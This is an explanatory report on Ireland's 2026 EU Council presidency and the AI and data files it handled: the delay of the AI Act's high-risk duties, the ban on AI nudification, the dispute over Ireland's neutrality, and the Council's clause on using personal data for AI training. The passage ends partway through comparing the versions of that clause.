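# Ireland's 2026 Presidency of the Council of the EU and its AI and digital files

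## November 2025 to June 2026: the omnibus proposals and the delay of the AI Act

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states amend and adopt EU laws, usually jointly with the European Parliament. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months at a time. Ireland holds this presidency from 1 July to 31 December 2026, while the EU is rewriting its rules on artificial intelligence, personal data and cybersecurity. The Council completed a large part of that rewriting on 29 June 2026, two days before Ireland's term began, when it adopted a regulation postponing the main duties of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

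### What a presidency can do

A presidency's power is mostly procedural. According to the Council of the EU's guide to the role, it plans and chairs meetings of ministers (with foreign ministers' meetings the main exception) and of about 150 working groups of civil servants. It decides when a file is discussed, drafts the compromise texts that governments negotiate, and represents them in negotiations with Parliament. The Irish Presidency lists those negotiations among its key tasks and accepts that it must act as an "honest broker", seeking agreement among member states rather than pushing its own national interest.

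Holding the Council presidency gives a country no extra votes. Most laws, including the AI Act, need the support of at least 15 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population, and Parliament must approve the same text. The presidency also cannot propose laws, which is the job of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU*, by the Dublin think tank IIEA, the presidency does not determine the EU's agenda on its own but can influence its pace. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, a scholarly overview, warns that governments have over time given the chair a range of procedural powers that the country holding it could use for its own ends.

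In the Council, a proposal starts in a working group. Once officials there have narrowed their differences, it goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU. Coreper approves a negotiating mandate, the common position that the presidency takes into talks with Parliament. Parliament meanwhile adopts its own position. Negotiators from both sides, with the Commission taking part, then settle one text in meetings called trilogues. Their deal is provisional until Parliament's plenary and the Council have approved it. The presidents of the two institutions then sign the text, and it takes effect after publication in the EU's Official Journal.

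### The package of November 2025

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its rules start in stages. By late 2025, its bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots, already applied. The most demanding rules, those for high-risk AI systems, had not yet started. They set requirements for suppliers on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. High-risk systems are either systems used for purposes that the Act lists as risky, such as hiring, education or border management, or safety components of products already under EU safety law, such as machines, lifts or toys. These high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products.

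Such broad requirements are hard to build to, so companies rely on harmonised standards to turn them into something an engineer can test. These are technical specifications from the European standardisation bodies, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission reported in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the standards for high-risk systems were missing, along with guidance and compliance tools. Member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products before sale.

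The proposal was part of a package the Commission published on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists the rest: a data strategy, a proposed regulation on digital wallets for businesses, and a second "omnibus", the EU's word for a law that amends several others at once. The AI omnibus covered the AI Act and, to a small extent, aviation rules. The data omnibus covered personal data, data sharing and cybersecurity, and included a clause on using personal data for AI that later became Ireland's main legislative task in this field.

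Splitting the proposals into two regulations mattered because the AI one had a deadline. Unless an amendment was in force by 2 August 2026, the first high-risk duties would apply as written, whether or not the standards were ready. That left eight and a half months for a procedure that often takes two years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, its press release on the final vote, the Council of the EU gave this date as the reason it and Parliament had treated the AI part "with utmost priority". The data omnibus, which reopened the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, could take longer without anything lapsing.

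### From proposal to law under Cyprus

Cyprus held the presidency from January to June 2026 and brokered this law. The main question was how the delay should work. The Commission had proposed a conditional delay, in which the high-risk duties would start a transition period after it confirmed by formal decision that standards or other support tools were available. If it never confirmed this, the duties would start on a final date. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) puts the possible postponement at up to 16 months. Companies therefore had to prepare for a start date that the Commission could announce at any point within those 16 months.

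Coreper approved the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) records that governments had added a ban on sexual deepfakes, which the Commission had not proposed, with a last-minute exception allowing police to generate synthetic child abuse material to infiltrate criminal networks. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March and wanted a similar ban. According to the European Parliament's press release on that position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members also replaced the Commission's condition with fixed dates, to make the timing predictable. The dates, which became law, were 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

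Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to a dispute over which products already covered by EU safety law should also have to follow the AI Act directly. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May that largely exempted machinery from the Act's direct application but kept other products subject to it.

The formal steps after that were quick. Coreper backed the deal on 13 May, as Agence Europe reported in *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). On the same day, the Council promised Parliament by letter that it would accept the text if Parliament voted for it unchanged, a promise cited in Parliament's resolution on the file, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Such letters are routine and spare both institutions a second reading.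 Parliament's two lead committees approved the agreement, and the plenary followed on 16 June. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) then proposed it as an "A" item, which ministers approve without debate. Ministers approved it on 29 June.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was signed and published during Ireland's term, although the deal was reached under the Cypriot presidency. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne signed for the Council on 8 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

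An Irish politician, Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group, did shape the content as one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on a file (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The other rapporteur was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative.

### Two products, old dates and new

Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs is high-risk because the AI Act lists employment as a high-risk area. A camera system that stops an industrial press when a hand comes too close is high-risk as a safety component if EU law requires an outside conformity assessment for the press.

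| | CV-screening tool | AI safety component in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start under the AI omnibus | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay | 16 months | 12 months |
| Where the duties will stand | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |

The last row covers the camera system, whose maker no longer has to apply the AI Act's requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (secondary rules that enter into force unless Parliament or the Council objects). These must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker's obligations therefore depend on rules that the Commission has yet to finish. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, the maker can rely on those written for the AI Act.

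The delay could also exempt the CV tool from the high-risk requirements. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, as long as their design does not change significantly, and the omnibus confirms that this covers every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells its tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged after December without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption was already in the Act, but moving the start date by 16 months extends it to products first sold in those months. Software that is updated often will presumably lose the exemption sooner.

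### The argument over the delay

The Commission argued for the delay on the grounds that the standards were not ready. If the duties had started in August 2026, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and perhaps pay for further changes when the standards arrived. The Commission estimated that its proposal as a whole would save businesses and administrations between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Its call for evidence in autumn 2025 drew 513 responses, which, by the Commission's account, converged on the need for simpler application of some digital rules.

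The Commission seems to have been right about the facts on readiness. ComplexDiscovery, citing the outlet Tech Policy Press, reported that by the June vote only eight member states had designated the market surveillance authorities that would police the Act. The other 19 had nobody to enforce its duties, which would therefore have protected few people there. Critics of the delay can cite the same figure, since governments had known the timetable since 2024 and a delay rewards those that ignored it.

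The objection on method is harder to answer. Instead of an impact assessment, which normally compares a proposal with its alternatives, the Commission produced a staff working document on costs and stakeholders' views. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options an assessment could meaningfully compare. But there plainly was another option, the fixed dates that Parliament and the Council preferred to the conditional start. The two designs differ in who carries the risk of late standards. An assessment could have compared them with each other, and with a shorter delay or none for the uses that worry people most.

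The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because neither the range of regulated systems nor the substantive requirements would change. This is a fair account of what the rules require, but much less so of when they apply. Someone whom a biased screening tool rejects in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the original law would have put in place by then. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission estimates the savings but not this loss. Vaid (2026), in *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, called the outcome "watered-down", which is an accurate description of the high-risk part.

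Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties for CV tools will start on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless another law postpones them. The regulation tries to reduce this risk by requiring the Commission to issue guidelines for makers of regulated products by 1 August 2027, and guidance with a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The second deadline leaves companies three months before the duties start.

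### What else the regulation changes

Some of the remaining changes ease the rules for companies. Small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, get several of the concessions that smaller firms already had. They can file technical documentation on a simplified form, which the bodies that assess products must accept. Most of their fines, though not those for prohibited practices, are capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. National authorities have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can develop and test AI systems before sale. The Commission's AI Office may also open one at EU level.

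The AI Act continues to apply in sectors such as medical devices, toys and lifts, but the Commission can waive individual requirements where the sector's own law gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

Elsewhere, Parliament and the Council partly kept two duties on companies that the Commission had wanted to remove. Under the AI Act, a provider can conclude that its system, though in a listed high-risk use, is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must then register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish this requirement, which would have left outsiders with no easy way to see who had opted out. The final law keeps it but shortens the form. The Commission had also wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a task for governments. The final law keeps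 a weaker duty on companies, which must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

Lawmakers similarly tightened the Commission's proposal on sensitive data. To find out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to companies that deploy such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The Commission's draft would have allowed processing "where necessary", but the final law allows it only where strictly necessary. The law also requires that other data, including synthetic data, cannot serve the purpose, that no other party gets access, and that the company deletes the data once it has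 corrected the bias.

National authorities still supervise most AI systems, but the omnibus gives the AI Office in Brussels sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both, such as a chatbot made by the firm that trained its underlying model. The Office also has sole charge of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions for systems built on a company's own model include critical infrastructure, regulated products, courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, enter and seal business premises, accept binding commitments, and impose fines. A company that refuses to cooperate can face additional daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can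 ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Commission estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could redeploy internally.

### The rules that started on 2 December 2026

Two provisions began to apply in the Irish presidency's final month. One concerns marking. Since 2 August 2026 providers of new generative AI systems have had to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. Systems already on the market by then got a grace period, which the Commission wanted to last six months and Parliament three. The compromise was four, ending on 2 December. (The Council's press release says three, which the dates in the regulation contradict.)

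The other is the ban on "nudification" and on AI-made child sexual abuse material. The nudification ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to that use of AI. It does not cover cartoonish depictions. The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent, with a narrow exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

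A company's liability depends on its role. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material. A provider of a general image generator also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such output without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, or screening prompts and results. A deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for failures to mark content. *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, in Irish Legal News, presents the ban as largely McNamara's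 achievement, though the Council had included a ban in its own mandate two weeks before Parliament voted.

Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate whom ComplexDiscovery quotes from Tech Policy Press, objects that the ban requires the depicted person to be identifiable, which raises the threshold for protection. Enforcement may prove the bigger difficulty. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. That was only a day after the ban took effect, too soon to judge it, but national authorities, not the AI Office, will mostly be responsible for small sites like these, and in June most member states had yet to name theirs. Euronews's *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is also asking Apple, Google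 and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

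## June and July 2026: Ireland's programme, its ministers and the dispute over its neutrality

The Irish government published its plans for the presidency on 10 June 2026, before the final votes on the AI omnibus. Ireland's Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, and its foreign minister, Helen McEntee, launched them with other ministers at Dublin Castle. In *Ireland Targets AI Omnibus, Child Safety in EU Presidency Agenda*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press, Carolan (2026) expected the formal adoption of the omnibus to be Ireland's most urgent digital task. But the Council adopted it before the Irish term began, so Ireland could start with the other digital files. The government aimed for agreement with Parliament on only two of them.

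Ministers also had to divide their time between digital policy and the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which was the government's "overarching priority". Magenta (2026) reported that Martin gave the budget the same prominence when he presented the plans to Parliament in Strasbourg on 7 July.

### What Ireland promised on each file

The most demanding deadlines came from the One Europe, One Market Roadmap, in which the Council, the Commission and Parliament agreed in April 2026 on target dates for economic and simplification laws. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Policy Programme* (2026) commits the government to treating the Roadmap's objectives as core priorities and describes the targets as "firmly ambitious and challenging". The table lists the main digital commitments from strongest to weakest.

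| File | What it would do | What Ireland promised |
|---|---|---|
| Data omnibus | Amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, data sharing and reports of cyber incidents | Aim for agreement with Parliament by the end of 2026, as in the Roadmap |
| European Business Wallet | Give companies a digital tool to identify themselves and exchange official documents across the EU | Advance trilogues, with a view to agreement as in the Roadmap |
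| Mobile Satellite Services Decision | Govern operators' access to radio frequencies for satellite links to mobile devices | Aim for a Council position by the end of the term |
| Digital Networks Act | Overhaul telecoms law to create a single market for connectivity | Partial compromise texts and a "substantial" progress report |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Build up European cloud and AI infrastructure and reduce dependence on outside suppliers | A progress report |
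| Cybersecurity Act revision | Update the tasks of the EU's cybersecurity agency, certification and supply-chain security | Advance discussions, with no stated end point |
| Digital age of majority | Set an age from which children could use services such as social media on their own | Advocate a decision at EU level |

Ireland promised only a progress report on the Cloud and AI Development Act, although the government listed stronger European capacity in cloud computing and AI among its main aims. A progress report records where talks stand and commits no member state to a text. The modest target is realistic for a large proposal, but it left the Act, which covers European infrastructure, without a deadline for agreement. The other file most directly about AI, on using people's data, had one.

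Ireland had only until December to obtain a negotiating mandate from the member states for the data omnibus and agree a text with Parliament. The government also promised to aim for agreement by then on three other omnibus packages, covering the environment, cars, and food and feed safety. Carolan thought the digital package was unlikely to be finished by the end of the year.

The government could do little more than campaign on children's safety, because a presidency cannot propose laws. It promised to press for a decision on the digital age of majority, prioritise legislation against child sexual abuse, and highlight "robust, privacy-preserving age verification", meaning checks that confirm a user's age without exposing more personal data than necessary. When a journalist at the launch asked about a social media ban for under-16s, Martin said he could "not guarantee" one would advance before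 the end of the year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ireland's European Union presidency will not disrupt Dáil's work*. The government's other political commitment was an AI summit in Dublin in October, which would bring together governments and companies but produce no legislation.

### What ministers had said about AI

Ireland had asked for a delay linked to standards before the Commission proposed one. On 14 October 2025 Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. *Ireland’s Proposed Priorities for Digital Simplification*, the paper attached to her letter, recommended "linking timeline for enforcement provisions to the availability of the standards and guidance" (Smyth, 2025). Five weeks later the Commission proposed a similar conditional delay for the high-risk rules. Ireland had therefore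 taken a position on the AI Act well before its presidency began, though the similarity does not prove that Smyth's letter led to the proposal, since many others also contributed to the Commission's call for evidence.

Ireland also asked in the paper for simplification to be based on evidence, including regulatory impact assessments. The Commission then produced the AI omnibus without an impact assessment. Ireland wanted the EU to systematically apply to digital rules the country-of-origin principle, under which a company answers mainly to the authorities of the country where it has its EU base. Smyth presented this as a way to help small companies selling across borders, but it would also tend to keep supervision of the largest American platforms in Dublin. On personal data and AI, Ireland asked only for clarity about how the AI Act fits with other digital laws, not for a new legal ground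 for training AI.

When negotiators reached their deal on the AI omnibus on 7 May 2026, the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, welcomed it as a balance between simpler rules and "clear and predictable safeguards". Smyth singled out the ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material, for which she said Ireland had been a "strong and determined advocate". Both statements appear in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Provisional agreement reached on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Neither mentions the postponement of the high-risk duties, even though that was the part of the law closest to Smyth's request.

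Ireland was still preparing to enforce the Act. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), dated 17 June, Burke and Smyth announced a bill to create an independent AI Office of Ireland as the central coordinating authority. Smyth connected the bill with the presidency, and said in The Anglo-Celt's *Smyth welcomes new Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* that meeting Ireland's obligations would strengthen the country's position as "an EU centre of excellence and digital regulatory hub". When the presidency began on 1 July, the bill was still at an early stage in the Seanad, the upper house of the Irish parliament.

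Other ministers mostly treated AI as part of economic policy. Carolan (2026), in *Ireland's Upcoming EU Presidency Puts its Big Tech Dependence in Spotlight*, counted only two uses of "digital" in McEntee's keynote at Europe House in January, both in the part on competitiveness. McEntee supported the simplification agenda there but did not name the digital omnibus. At Dublin Castle on 10 June, the Taoiseach likewise placed AI within the Roadmap, whose purpose was to "drive the AI and digital transformation for the benefit of all" (Martin, 2026, *Remarks by Taoiseach Micheál Martin TD*).

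Ministers also described two roles for Ireland that are hard to reconcile. Thomas Byrne, the minister of state for European affairs, said in an interview that "we have to be an honest broker". Smyth hoped that the AI summit would make Ireland "the bridge between Europe and the global tech sector". Brokering between 27 governments requires Ireland to represent no particular interest, but its link to the technology industry is useful mainly if Europe listens to the industry. Carolan quotes both remarks and concludes that Ireland wanted to look good to Europe and to American investors at a time when the two were in conflict.

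### "Not deregulation"

In the Policy Programme the government insisted that "simplification is about better regulation, not deregulation". One test is whether a change makes a duty easier to meet or removes some of the protection it gave. For example, a company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it under several EU laws. The data omnibus would simplify this by letting the company report through a single entry point, and the authorities would still learn about the attack.

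The clause on AI and personal data, by contrast, would make it easier for companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, a GDPR ground for using personal data without consent. That might make the law clearer, but would also give people less control over their data. The programme's telecommunications chapter, which contains the target for the data omnibus, uses incident reporting as its example and doesn't mention this clause. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine's *Ireland's digital moment* drew a similar distinction between changes that are genuine simplification and others that need "far more scrutiny than a fast-track process allows".

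The government promised to uphold fundamental rights while cutting burdens, but it set a date for agreement without setting a test for whether the agreement upheld those rights. Anyone can check in December whether a deal exists, so negotiators are presumably under pressure to put speed first.

Still, the programme as a whole is not deregulatory. Age verification, laws against child abuse and tougher supply-chain security would all add rules, and the government praised the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, as effective. Carolan saw an intention to "aggressively pursue" a rollback of digital regulation, which is a fair reading of the omnibus target but not of these other commitments.

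### The call for Ireland to step aside

On 9 July more than 50 academics published an open letter asking Ireland to recuse itself from digital and corporate tax files for its whole term. The *Financial Times* and newspapers across Europe carried it. The signatories included Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard, known for her work on surveillance by technology companies, the economist Mariana Mazzucato, and several researchers at Irish universities. They proposed that Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January 2027, run the negotiations instead. By early August the letter had close to a hundred signatories. The full text is in the AI Accountability Lab's *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters*.

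Their central claim was that Ireland's reliance on large foreign companies creates "insurmountable conflicts of interest". The figures on that reliance are not seriously disputed. *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, found that two companies paid almost 40% of Irish corporate tax in 2024, roughly €11 billion. The council did not name them, but *Ireland takes EU presidency with Big Tech conflict* (Stan, 2026) identifies them as Apple and Microsoft. Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology companies operate in Ireland, and more than 100,000 people there work in the sector.

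Much of this tax depends on where companies book their profits. *The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Dempsey and Marchese, 2026), an article supporting scrutiny of the presidency, cites the country-by-country accounts that Microsoft published on 30 June. Ireland accounted for 38% of the revenue and pre-tax profit in those accounts. Profit came to about $7 million for each Irish employee, compared with an average of $375,000 across the company. A government that gets so much of its revenue from a few taxpayers has reason to worry about their opinion of it, even without a threat.

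The academics also criticised Ireland's record as a regulator. Because so many technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, its Data Protection Commission enforces the GDPR against them on behalf of the whole EU. The open letter accuses Ireland of failing to conclude a single EU-wide inquiry into Google, and objects that one of the current commissioners was formerly Meta's chief lobbyist there. The regulator's defenders point out that it has imposed more than €4 billion in fines, the highest total of any EU data protection authority. They attribute its slow pace to the Irish courts, where companies often challenge its decisions.

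The total is a poor measure of how strict the regulator is, partly because Ireland has the largest companies to fine. Dempsey and Marchese add that in the case that led to Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, the Irish regulator at first recommended no financial penalty. It changed course after an intervention by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. A data protection authority is also legally independent of its government, so its record is only indirect evidence of how ministers and diplomats will chair a negotiation.

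Companies' access to those ministers is more relevant. The Irish Times (2026) reported in February that Meta had used the government's public consultation on the presidency to ask for EU AI legislation to be paused and rethought. Meta also wanted Ireland to focus on scrapping the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The Policy Programme includes "promoting high standards and digital fairness" among the presidency's actions, so the government did not simply adopt Meta's requests.

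Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM also had a more regular channel through their seats on the enterprise department's digital advisory forum, which met on the first day of the presidency. According to the minutes, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 1 July 2026* (2026), one of the forum's subgroups had drawn up recommendations for Ireland's presidency priorities, including a "simplified and competitive" EU digital framework. Such consultation is common, and much of the meeting dealt with routine subjects such as electronic invoicing. The members who attended came from companies, business groups and an investment firm, and none came from a privacy or consumer organisation.

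Shortly after the letter appeared, photographs showed Burke dining with Meta executives at the US ambassador's residence in Dublin. Dempsey and Marchese, citing the *Irish Independent*, write that they discussed the digital agenda for the presidency. In the week before 7 October, Google hosted a reception in Brussels for Irish policymakers, diplomats and industry figures to mark the presidency, while protesters across the road held signs reading "Shame on Ireland" and "Break up Google". One protester, Benedetta Brevini, a KU Leuven professor who had signed the letter, told The Brussels Times that she feared "state capture", in which companies gain so much influence over a government that it can no longer decide in its citizens' interest.

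### Ireland's answer and its defenders

Ireland did not step aside. At a press conference the day after the letter appeared, Burke rejected the charge, saying Ireland had "a very strong track record of being an independent, honest broker". The Taoiseach also insisted on Ireland's role as an honest broker. In October a presidency spokesperson told The Brussels Times that Ireland was working "with determination" for a deal that would reduce burdens on business "while fully upholding data privacy and fundamental rights". The spokesperson would not comment on whether Ireland was acting as an honest broker.

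Barry Colfer, research director at the IIEA, pointed out that Ireland was holding its eighth presidency and said its officials take the broker's role "really seriously". He also argued that Ireland's position on digital rules was "not unique" and reflected a wider division of views within the EU. A draft that served only Irish interests would not get the votes it needs in the Council. But if many governments already want looser rules, a sympathetic chair can still help them prevail.

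Scott (2026), in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda is Really Set*, went further and argued that critics were wrong to blame Ireland. Ireland's published digital priorities closely follow those of the Commission under Ursula von der Leyen, which has moved from writing digital rules to promoting AI and competitiveness. Because presidencies inherit their files, Scott argued, people who dislike this direction should take their objections to Brussels. Scott also noted that nobody made comparable calls for France to withdraw when it chaired talks on farm policy in 2022, although it was the EU's largest agricultural producer and biggest recipient of farm funding.

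The French example shows that the EU accepts chairs with a large stake in a file. It does not fully answer Brevini's concern, because French farmers are citizens with votes, while most of the companies that worry her are foreign. Irish ministers also described their role less modestly than Scott did. At the launch in June, McEntee called the presidency "an opportunity for Ireland to help shape Europe’s agenda for six months" (*Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Trade, Helen McEntee TD*).

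Scott is right that the Commission chose the files and that the Roadmap set the main dates. But a presidency also writes the compromise texts, and its published priorities reveal little about them. He made his argument in July, two months before the privacy group noyb obtained a draft in which the Irish presidency appeared to go further than the Commission on the use of personal data for AI.

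## July to October 2026: personal data for AI training

Ireland took over the data omnibus on 1 July 2026 without a negotiating mandate. Under the Cypriot presidency, the Council had spent six months removing many of the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR, until a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time. Ireland secured a mandate on 21 October. It includes a clause on using personal data for AI that the Council had rejected in April.

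### What Ireland inherited

Under the legitimate interest ground, a company can use personal data without consent only if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. AI developers often rely on this ground when they train models on text from the web. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a German legal commentary, current law already allows this, depending on the data, the purpose and the risks in each case. The Commission wanted to add an Article 88c confirming that developing and operating AI could qualify as a legitimate interest.

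The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data. Companies often pseudonymise data, replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. Under its definition, such data might no longer count as personal for a company that could not identify the people in it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

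The Council's first compromise text, dated 20 February, dropped the new definition. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed both this change and the removal of a power for the Commission to make its own rules on pseudonymisation. Supporters of the reform disagreed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) regretted losing that power more than losing the definition, because the power would have taken some of the interpretation away from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

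The AI clause, Article 88c, lasted a few weeks longer. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) records Latvia's objection in March that rules for a single technology would undermine a law written to apply to all technologies. The second compromise text, of 15 April, removed the clause. According to Agence Europe (2026), this went beyond what the EDPB and Wiewiórowski's office had asked for in their joint opinion in February, which supported the clause provided that it came with safeguards.

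Cyprus partly reversed its position in May. Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reports that a text of 21 May included new language to that effect, but only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation without creating a rule. Business groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give companies certainty and that national authorities might interpret it differently. Denmark wrote in June that it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI with Article 88c removed (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026).

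Coreper was due to approve a mandate on 26 June, but the item came off the agenda. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech association that had lobbied for a postponement, lists Germany, Czechia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria as the governments that wanted more time. They represent about half of the EU's population, enough to block a mandate, which needs the support of governments representing 65%. Ireland therefore had to win over some of them, and several wanted the GDPR loosened further. That gave any presidency a reason to bring back the AI clause, whatever its own interests.

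### The Irish draft

By mid-July the Irish presidency was consulting governments on pseudonymisation, AI and cookies. Its new draft was dated 3 September. According to Le Fil IA's *Europe : menace sur le consentement pour entrainer des IA* (2026), Politico obtained the draft and reported that Ireland wanted legitimate interests to include training AI on personal data and placing cookies that measure how well online advertising works.

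noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, published the draft on 21 September. The AI clause was back as a full article, now numbered 88bis. In noyb's *KI* (2026), the group also released comments in which the German government asked for more. Germany wanted to limit people's rights to obtain information from AI companies and to have false data about themselves corrected.

Two days later the European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) objected that Ireland had removed important safeguards from the Commission's version. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) lists these safeguards as an exclusion for children, data minimisation (using no more data than necessary), transparency and the right to object. The point about children is overstated, because the Commission's clause gave their interests particular weight but did not exclude them. The GDPR's general rule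 on legitimate interest already gives their interests that weight, as ETUCE partly acknowledged.

Governments were divided over the clause. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reports that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia made the argument about technological neutrality. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for further changes to the omnibus, and Germany pushed hardest. In late September, Germany stopped a vote on the mandate and proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR entirely. Observers thought this unrealistic, and even some of Germany's allies would not back it.

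Ireland's next draft, of 2 October, made a concession to the other side by adding a reference to the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR, which some governments had requested. Coreper discussed the omnibus on 7 October, and agreement followed two weeks later.

### Did Ireland go further than the Commission?

The table compares the four versions of the AI rules.

| | Commission, Article 88c (Nov 2025) | Council text (15 April 2026) | Irish draft (3 Sept) | Mandate, Article 88bis (21 Oct) |
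|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and operating AI systems and models | No AI clause | As in the Commission's version | As in the Commission's version |
| Balancing test | Written into the clause | The GDPR's general test | The general test, by reference | The general test, by reference |
| Safeguards | Include data minimisation and transparency | General GDPR duties | None specific to AI | Reference to general GDPR duties |
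| Right to object | Unconditional | Existing right | Existing right, not mentioned | Existing right, mentioned |
| Sensitive data | New exception for AI, with a duty to remove data found | Exception limited to incidental and residual data | Exception kept | Exception limited to incidental and residual data, with a duty to delete data found |

The critics are largely right about the AI clause. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes the right to object in the Commission's proposal as unconditional, so anyone could have had their data removed without giving a reason. Article 21 is weaker because people must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. The Commission's clause also set minimisation and transparency duties specifically for AI, while the mandate relies on the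 more general duties elsewhere in the GDPR.

noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's response to the mandate, dismisses its references to existing safeguards because they would apply anyway. For processing based on legitimate interest, that is correct. But KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a detailed German account of the mandate, reads it as extending the right to object to AI processing on any legal ground. Today the right does not cover processing that a company bases on a contract, for example, so on that reading the mandate adds a little.

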